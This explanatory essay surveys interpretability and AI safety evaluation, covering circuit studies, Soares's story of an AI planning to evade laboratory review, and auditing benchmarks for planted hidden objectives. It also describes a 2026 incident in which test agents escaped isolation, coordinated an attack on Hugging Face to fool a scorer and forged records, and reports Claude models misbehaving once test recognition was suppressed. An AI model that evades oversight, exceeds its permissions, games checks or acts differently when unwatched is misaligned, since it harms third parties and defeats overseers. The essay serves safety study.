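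Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm by using the wrong mathematics, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a disorderly mixture of every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. These networks multiply by treating each number as a power of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 3.

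### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation of how a network works can sometimes help to prove that it will be right at least a certain share of the time. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers that have to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

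The network learned a simple algorithm. It gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number is 40 and the next largest is 38, it gives 40 about 12 times as much attention as 38.

To prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy from this explanation, a program computes the effect of the parts the explanation covers and assumes that everything else pushes the network towards a wrong answer as strongly as it could. If the network would still choose the right number, the program counts that input as correct. Otherwise it counts the input as wrong, even though the real network may get it right, so the total number counted as correct can be too low but never too high.

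Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this. The table shows three of them, with the bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

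The middle proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 9, 40, 17, 22, the program checks inputs made up of the largest number (40), the last number (22) and either 9 or 17. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could prove that a network that gets all of these right also gets the original right. This takes about four million times less calculation than running every input, and the guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

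The shortest proofs rely most on the explanation, so its inaccuracies weaken them most. For example, some treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, which is nearly true. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that fit this description more closely. A good guarantee is therefore evidence that the explanation is accurate, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanism-level explanation.

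The main obstacle is small errors that nobody can explain. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out and change the score by about 10. But someone who can't show why they cancel has to allow for a change of up to 100. In a network with many layers, the allowance for one layer's errors also increases the allowance needed for the next. With some strategies, Gross and colleagues could guarantee only about 0.0003 per cent accuracy for networks that were almost always right.

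They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. They suggest that one option is to estimate the errors' typical effect instead of their worst possible effect. That might work for larger models, but it would give up the certainty of a proof.

Dullien wanted a bound like this for undesirable text, but "undesirable" has no exact meaning. Gross and colleagues could calculate their bound because "the largest of four numbers" is exactly defined.

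### Tracing steps in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute, which here had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, and copy the original's attention. They then graph how the features influence one another and remove those that matter little.

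"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method, attribution graphs, gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper includes only successes, and says that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The corrections added to make the graphs match the model's actual computation have no readable meaning, and the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

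Since the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. In the example about the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a step through Texas. If this is right, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

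The researchers were more surprised by how the model writes rhymes. They had expected it to improvise each line and find a rhyme only at the end. But when the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the last word of the next line, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed some in the others, or the model may not always plan.

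This is evidence against the common argument that a language model cannot plan further ahead because it produces one token at a time. In this case, the model learned a different algorithm from the one its training rule would lead people to expect.

However, each graph explains one prompt. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same structure, so some explanations probably extend to similar questions, but Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that the mechanisms they found operate beyond their examples. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations still concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, which are very different from an agent's work on a changing website.

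### Failures predicted from a sparse network

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI models from the earlier quotation-mark example. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. The researchers looked for circuits, the smallest sets of parts that can do a particular task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

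The clearest successful prediction came from one of these circuits. A Python list can contain other lists, and each opens and closes with a square bracket. The model has to write two closing brackets at the end of an inner list but only one at the end of a simple list. The circuit detects opening brackets, takes their average over all the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

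An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the circuit treats a list as nested when there are more than 0.15 opening brackets per token. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model gets it right. If the same list grows to 100 tokens, the average falls to 0.02 and the model closes only one bracket. The model can also make the opposite error and close two brackets on a simple list if a comment before it contains an unmatched opening bracket, which raises the average.

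Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, then produced both in the model. The mistake with long lists also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. Testers who tried only short lists would have missed it, and they would have had no particular reason to try long ones.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues write that people could not feasibly use the method to build or fully explain the most capable models. Another group reported in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models one at a time, but could not do so for ordinary models.

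Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a single important type of behaviour, such as deception. Their early experiments involved a much simpler behaviour, choosing which type of quotation mark to use. They changed a feature for the type of mark in a sparse model and transferred the change to an ordinary model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark.

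### Many explanations for one small network

Even if an explanation fits perfectly, others may fit too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are at least two ways to calculate this, which give the same answers by different steps: "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

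The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, which makes more than 45,000 explanations for one network, most of them incompatible with each other. When the researchers started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

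Larger networks usually had more explanations. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from such small networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

An explanation of a network may be good enough if people can use it to predict and control what the network does. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient.

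This is a reasonable reply as long as the explanations agree on every input that people care about. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every explanation has to fit them all. A commercial model receives inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a coding model has tampered with tests only on long tasks that it had already failed several times. One explanation might attribute the tampering to the failures and another to the length of the task. Both fit the record, but only the second implies that the model might tamper during a long task that is going well.

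Another reply is that many of the competing explanations may describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their main task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits using common and rare tokens, and the circuits looked different. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance.

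The researchers also built small networks that did use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they overlooked such a difference in the language models. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher has to make during such an analysis, each in ways that a competent researcher could defend, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The first reply therefore works for some tasks and methods, and a developer would have to check whether it works for the explanation in question.

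### Prediction and redescription

If an explanation restates what a model did on the inputs researchers studied and implies nothing about other inputs, it is only a redescription. A redescription can be hard to tell apart from an explanation that predicts behaviour on other inputs, even when researchers have changed a model's internals and seen its answers change.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons that affected how a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. These neurons may therefore help the model recall capitals.

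Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, and almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on that steady signal, but the signal showed no sign of containing information about a particular city. Someone who knew about these neurons could correctly predict the effect of switching them off, but would still be wrong about what they did.

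A second experiment used questions that require an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the model has to identify Simba before it can answer Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was Simba, and the model then answered Simba to the harder question too. This kind of switch worked for 26 of 32 questions across three models. A few of the neurons were often enough, and in many cases two groups with no neuron in common could each change which answer the model ranked higher. But neurons chosen for one question had much weaker effects on others. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion weights.

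Explanations of a model's internals tend to be weakest for its mistakes, which safety researchers most need to understand. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it tested reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. A circuit that does not reproduce a mistake cannot explain why the model made it. Circuits can also change substantially when researchers replace some of the examples used to find them with others that mean the same, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out.

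The explanation of the bracket circuit did better because it identified an operation, averaging, that applies to any list. Anyone could use it to predict the model's behaviour on an untried list, and the prediction could have been wrong. Researchers had no such rule for the 12 neurons in the *Lion King* question. To predict deception in the same way, researchers would need to know which circumstances trigger it and how the model gets from those circumstances to a false answer. They could then test their explanation in circumstances unlike the ones they had studied.

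Researchers can make such a test more convincing by committing to an interpretation in advance. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, decided what each group of features meant before they measured what happened when they changed it, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

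## Is the danger inside the mechanism or in how it meets the world?

Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a model may have no separate part that produces deception, so researchers who look for one to predict deception may not find it. A system that is good at noticing what would help it reach its goals may also notice when deceiving people would help, through the same general abilities it uses to solve other problems.

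Soares was responding to researchers who hoped to train AI systems not to deceive. People already knew that a detector may miss the beginnings of a deceptive thought, and that training a system against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Soares describes a case in which the detector works as designed and the system deceives people anyway.

### A deceptive plan made of harmless steps

Soares imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it an internal safeguard that recognises the beginnings of a deceptive thought and stops it. The story then goes like this:

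1. The AI prepares an unusually long list of instructions and checks it for problems. Its records show that long lists lead to long delays. In fact the operators are reading these lists and throwing many of them away, but the AI has no memory of the ones they threw away. From the delays it does remember, it estimates a chance of more than 1 per cent that the new list will block the laboratory for 200 years. That averages out at more than two years.
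2. It looks for a pattern and finds that the delays depend partly on how unfamiliar the instructions are, and perhaps on the operators. Its next thought would be about avoiding the operators' review, so the safeguard stops it.
3. Another process in the AI, which watches for stalled work, treats this as a fault and restarts the reasoning. It stalls again.
4. The AI then tries a method that has solved other problems. It redraws the situation as a network of points and connections, in which some points stand for operators and some numbers for how carefully they check. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first.
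5. The AI translates the solution back and finds that every step makes sense. It notices that something prevents it from thinking about the original problem directly, and starts to fix that.

An ordinary route planner could carry out step 4. Suppose a long list sent on Monday waits 40 hours for a careful operator. The same list sent on Friday, after a dozen short ones, waits three hours for a hurried operator. A program that finds the quickest route will choose Friday. An engineer could prove that the program works correctly and find nothing in it about deceiving anyone.

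The safeguard misses the plan because it has never had to work on abstract networks. Extending it to such networks might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route data. Soares thinks this is the main obstacle. An AI loses little by avoiding obvious deception, but it would lose most of its usefulness if it avoided combining good ideas in new ways. He therefore expects training against deception to seem successful in weaker systems, which can deceive only in direct ways, and thinks this would be poor evidence that it works in stronger ones.

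Soares admits the story is fanciful. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would get around the safeguard in such an elaborate way when something more mundane might work. Soares thought this was a fair question, and in a footnote he gives a simpler case in which an AI decides it isn't clever enough for a job and writes another AI to do it, without copying the safeguard into it.

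Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. One is to build an AI for which deception never serves any of its goals, so that correct reasoning about whether to deceive people would lead it not to. The other is to make sure that it never combines its ideas in a way that reveals the benefits of deception, which would require people to understand its reasoning very well. His argument is therefore a reason to want an explanation of the learned algorithm that goes deeper than a list of suspicious features.

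Changing the AI's surroundings can sometimes help with the first solution. If the laboratory answered every list after exactly one day, the delays would give the AI no reason to avoid the review, though it might still find other reasons.

### Two uses of the same email

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related conclusion by considering how AI is misused. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder about a deadline and a request to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write any emails.

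Such a case is harder for interpretability than Soares's. A model that receives the same request from a criminal and from an office manager may carry out the same computation for both. If it does, and one in 1,000 people who ask for such an email is a criminal, then someone who knows exactly how the model wrote the email can still say only that there is a one in 1,000 chance that a criminal asked for it.

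Someone who can see more than one request from an account has more evidence about who is using it. Suppose 30 per cent of the criminals, but only one honest customer in 10,000, ask for versions of the email addressed to hundreds of strangers. By Bayes' rule, about 75 per cent of the accounts that do this belong to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think it is easier to identify misuse afterwards from an account's whole history than to build a model that judges each request correctly. They want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, to be placed where the harm would happen.

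They add that even a model that never wrote anything false could help mislead people. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

Engineers in other fields already judge safety this way. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Research on general-purpose models usually concerns upstream safety, which covers dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to escape human control.

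Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that cheat to earn rewards. They also accept that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

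The email example also depends on how much of the job people give the model. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has access to all the evidence of a crime. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several accounts so that no single conversation reveals the purpose.

### What researchers could still find inside

Soares's argument still leaves researchers something to look for inside AI systems. If two systems work with the same laboratory and only one evades the review, the difference must be in the systems. A propensity that appears only in certain circumstances still belongs to the system, just as a dry sugar lump is soluble.

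A system that works out how to get past a reviewer must represent something about the reviewer. In Soares's story, the network contains points representing the operators and numbers representing how carefully they check. Anyone who could read the network would see that the plan works by sending the list when nobody will look at it closely.

But researchers may fail to find a representation even if it exists. The same kind of network could describe a board game or a delivery round, and a detector trained on obvious lies would have to recognise deception in a form that was absent from its training data. Bailey and colleagues' attacks on probes show that a model can carry out a harmful task while a detector classifies its internal activity as harmless. Soares's opponents need a detector that still works when the form changes, and can't rely only on the information being somewhere in the model.

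An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers could give a model many tasks, make deception useful in half of them, and disguise some as problems about schedules or routes. They would build the deception detector beforehand, without using the disguised tasks. The internal view would gain support if the detector found the deceptive plans, rarely flagged honest ones, and pointed to something researchers could disable without damaging the model's ability to plan. Soares's view would gain support if the model found a new way to deceive each time they disabled an old one, and stopped only when they changed the tasks so that deception was no longer useful. Because he expects weak systems to look honest after training, a fair test of his claim would need a very capable model.

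### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a target program using one specified weakness. The test's designers meant this to be possible for every target, but they estimate that it is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of them.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other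 things. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

The agents' written reasoning shows why they attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had found a general way to work out the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they had. Instead they searched for ways to deceive the scorer, and that search led to the attack.

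Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. But when METR classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not check these classifications closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that wanted to know how the scorer worked.

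Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified going on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one tried to.

Some of this fits Soares's argument. Persistence and collaboration are useful and not deceptive in themselves, but they contributed to a huge joint effort to fool a scorer when agents had impossible tasks and a way to communicate. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's observation that the agents rarely gave up on seemingly impossible tasks, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

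Other details fit it less well. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and did not need to disguise the plan as an abstract network. The deception was also useless, because they were trying to fool a check that they falsely believed existed. Nobody could have discovered that belief by studying only the test and its scorer. The agents may also have learned a more specific tendency to cheat. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

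The incident cannot show whether the models contained a distinct mechanism for deception. METR's researchers studied transcripts and messages, not weights or internal activity. They couldn't ask the research model new questions because OpenAI had deactivated it, and the agreed scope of their work excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

### Whether anyone could have known in time

The agents began using their main message board late on 8 July, a little over two days before they started extracting data from Hugging Face. By 10 July most of the messages were about ways to trick the scorer. Someone reading them would have expected large-scale cheating, though not necessarily an attack on another company.

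OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The dates make this plausible, but the system was not running on these tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points out that being able to detect a problem in one transcript is different from raising a useful alarm across millions.

People also have to act on an alarm. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but said there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how important the messages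 were. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

All of these warnings came from what the agents did on the network, so nobody needed to understand the learned algorithm to receive them. A better explanation of the models might have persuaded staff to take the June alert more seriously, but they already had enough evidence to stop the test.

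The investigation afterwards was an example of what Wiener feared, understanding that comes too late. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught its agents making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that its own agents had lied.

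The transcripts were not fully reliable either. About 7 per cent contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. Those METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

An account of a model in isolation can reveal a lot about its capability, though less than a developer might expect. METR believes that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some ruined their own chances of completing their tasks to get information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this, and neither would an explanation of the learned algorithm, unless researchers also used it to work out what many copies would do together.

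An explanation of the learned algorithm could be most valuable for estimating propensity, but only if it includes the conditions under which the model acts. Suppose it showed that a model starts an attack in one in 1,000 tasks that it cannot solve, and never in any other task. If 20,000 agents running the model each attempt one task, and 35 per cent of the tasks are ones it cannot solve, the developer should expect about seven attacks. If it can solve every task, there would be none. The model is the same in both cases, so to predict the number of attacks, the developer also needs to know what share of the tasks it cannot solve.

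This calculation assumes that the agents act independently, but in July they did not. On the message board, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them made a breakthrough. An agent's propensity to take part therefore depended partly on what the others were doing.

Opportunity depends mostly on things outside the model, such as who is using it, which systems it can reach and whether anyone is watching. Nobody can learn from a model's weights that a link in an email leads to a fake login page, or that the staff on call will let a test continue. OpenAI had tried to limit opportunity by isolating its agents, but they were capable enough to get out of the isolated environment. A developer who relies on restricting what a model can reach still needs to know whether the model can remove the restriction.

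## Can inspection show that a danger is absent?

A developer who wants to be sure that a model will not try to remove its restrictions has to show that something is absent from the model, which is much harder than showing that something is present. If researchers find a mechanism for harmful plans and confirm that it works, they know that the model is dangerous even if they understand nothing else about it. If they find none, the model could still have one in a place they didn't look or in a form they couldn't recognise.

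Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing such a mechanism, and researchers perfectly understand 30 per cent of its parts. If the mechanism is equally likely to be in any part and they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. The compact proofs for small transformers used worst-case assumptions for whatever was unexplained, but that worked only because the networks were tiny and their task was exactly defined.

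Researchers who examined every part of a model could still miss a danger in an unfamiliar form. Someone searching for features linked to lying would not find the plan in Soares's story, because the plan looked like a problem about routes. Theoretical work in cryptography shows that a deliberately planted fault can stay hidden even from someone with full access to a model's weights.

Researchers also have no record of a model's real intentions to check the result against. Surgeons may later discover whether a scan that found no tumour was right. But if a detector clears a model and the model behaves well for a year, it may be safe or may not yet have met the circumstances in which it would do harm.

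### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are harmful, and an inspection method catches 80 per cent of the harmful models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful models | 80 | 20 |
| 900 safe models | 45 | 855 |

Of the 875 models with a clean result, 20 (about 2.3 per cent) are harmful. A clean result from this method is therefore a good reason to worry less about a model, but some risk remains.

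That figure depends on knowing the catch rate. If *c* is the share of harmful models that the method catches, then:

chance of harm after a clean result = 0.1(1 − *c*) / (0.1(1 − *c*) + 0.855)

If the method catches 20 per cent of harmful models, a model with a clean result still has an 8.6 per cent chance of being harmful. A developer who thinks catch rates of 80 and 20 per cent are equally likely should expect the method to miss 50 of the 100 harmful models, so the chance after a clean result is about 5.5 per cent.

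To reduce the chance to one in 1,000, the method would have to catch more than 99 per cent of harmful models. This is very hard to show. Researchers would need to test the method on about 300 harmful models without a single miss, because a method that catches exactly 99 per cent still has a 5 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row. Those models would also have to resemble the harmful ones that developers might produce, and nobody has such a collection.

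### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can begin to test inspection by building models with a known fault and asking people who don't know about the fault to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of earning rewards in ways its designers had not intended, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

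This shows that an audit can succeed even when a model has learned to hide something. But four teams are too few to establish a success rate, since three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The teams also examined only one model, so the result doesn't show what share of other hidden objectives they would find. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities and could not be identified from their outputs alone.

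People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it many more models to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

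The researchers trained some of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the intended behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which it had appeared. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by also penalising confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

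The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most runs. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
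| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Editing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model. They worked this well only when another AI model supplied many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored the tool.

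Tools that read or edit internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and then to imitate evasive answers. For models trained with penalties for confessing, the tools lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. The edit meant to increase honesty did harm because it often produced false confessions, which the auditor then investigated.

One behaviour was a bias against laws to regulate AI. In one version of this model, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation. With the best tools that didn't use the model's internals, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to programming problems. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of these problems, which gave the auditor the clue it needed, but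 the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 51.3 per cent for the easiest type and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. If an inspection caught 22.2 per cent of harmful models and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe ones, a clean result would lower a 10 per cent chance that a model was harmful only to 8.3 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, because the experiment did not measure how often the auditor would have accused a safe model. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the auditor always made ten guesses.

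### Would a natural objective be harder to find?

Researchers can compare inspection methods and discover their weaknesses by planting a behaviour in a model and checking which methods find it. If a method misses the planted behaviour, developers have good reason not to rely on it. Success is harder to interpret, because a harmful tendency that arises during ordinary training may be quite different from a planted one.

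Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity, and people can often interpret the change. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose tendencies emerged more diffusely. For example, a commercial model might learn to tamper with tests through thousands of small rewards for persistence and high scores, and the mechanism behind the tampering might overlap with the one that makes the model good at programming.

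The researchers trained their models to conceal what they did. A bad habit that a model learns by accident might be easier to find, because the model may not try to hide it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about deceiving the scorer.

The benchmark cannot show which of these effects is larger. All 56 models started from the same original model, yet the auditor was more than twice as successful after one kind of training as after another. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents how hard future models will be to audit. Developers can reject a poor auditing method by testing it on planted behaviours, but they can't infer from those tests how often a good method would catch a model that became harmful without anyone intending it.

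### Removing the signs of a test

An inspection can also mislead when the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes the best-documented example, in which the model misbehaved only after researchers had suppressed its recognition of a test.

Anthropic compared the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. Several features related to fake or fictional content had become more active when the model read scenarios designed to tempt it. The researchers suppressed these features one at a time. They did the same with directions they had found by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

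| Test | Model said it was a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A strong edit might make any model behave strangely, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features by the same amount. The model never misbehaved when they did this, which suggests that the misbehaviour depended on which features were suppressed. Most of the relevant edits still produced misbehaviour in 5 per cent of cases or fewer. Without any edit, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the invented temptations and over 40 per cent of the sabotage tests, so some of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5 seems to be real.

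In one scenario, nobody was recording the model's actions, and it could delete files that revealed its own misconduct. It normally refused, without saying that it was in a test. After an edit to the model made the situation seem less like a test, it deleted the files. This suggests that a model can behave better because it recognises a test, even when it does not say so. However, the edited model did not discuss whether to delete the files, so the edit may instead have weakened its reasoning.

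A model can recognise a test without planning to fool anyone. After the edits, the model mostly failed by going along with harmful instructions rather than by pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Similarly, a person may drive more carefully beside a police car without planning to speed later. Whether or not the model intends to deceive, the test underestimates how often the harmful behaviour will occur when nobody seems to be watching.

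Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed most during training, but said this did not conclusively rule deception out. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to it recognising that it was being tested. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests because the model kept recognising them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying it did not trust those tests to represent how the model would behave in similar real situations.

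### The 2026 models

Anthropic repeated the experiment with later models. When it suppressed signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but its other behaviour changed little. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two explanations that Anthropic considered. One is that the model is more willing to help criminals in real use than in tests. The other is that asking whether a request is a test is one way the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this about requests from real criminals. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

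The result was similar for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The edited model still misbehaved less than the unedited Opus 4.6. *Overview*, another page of the summary, reports that in about 29 per cent of the conversations in one audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception than in earlier models but still considered it modest.

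The small effects are encouraging. If these models were behaving well only because they recognised tests, removing that recognition should have changed their behaviour far more. But the researchers could suppress only the signs they had identified. According to Mowshowitz, the edits to Opus 4.6 made the model mention tests less often but may have done much less to reduce recognition it didn't mention. To trust a small effect, a developer would again have to show that something is absent, in this case any remaining recognition of tests.

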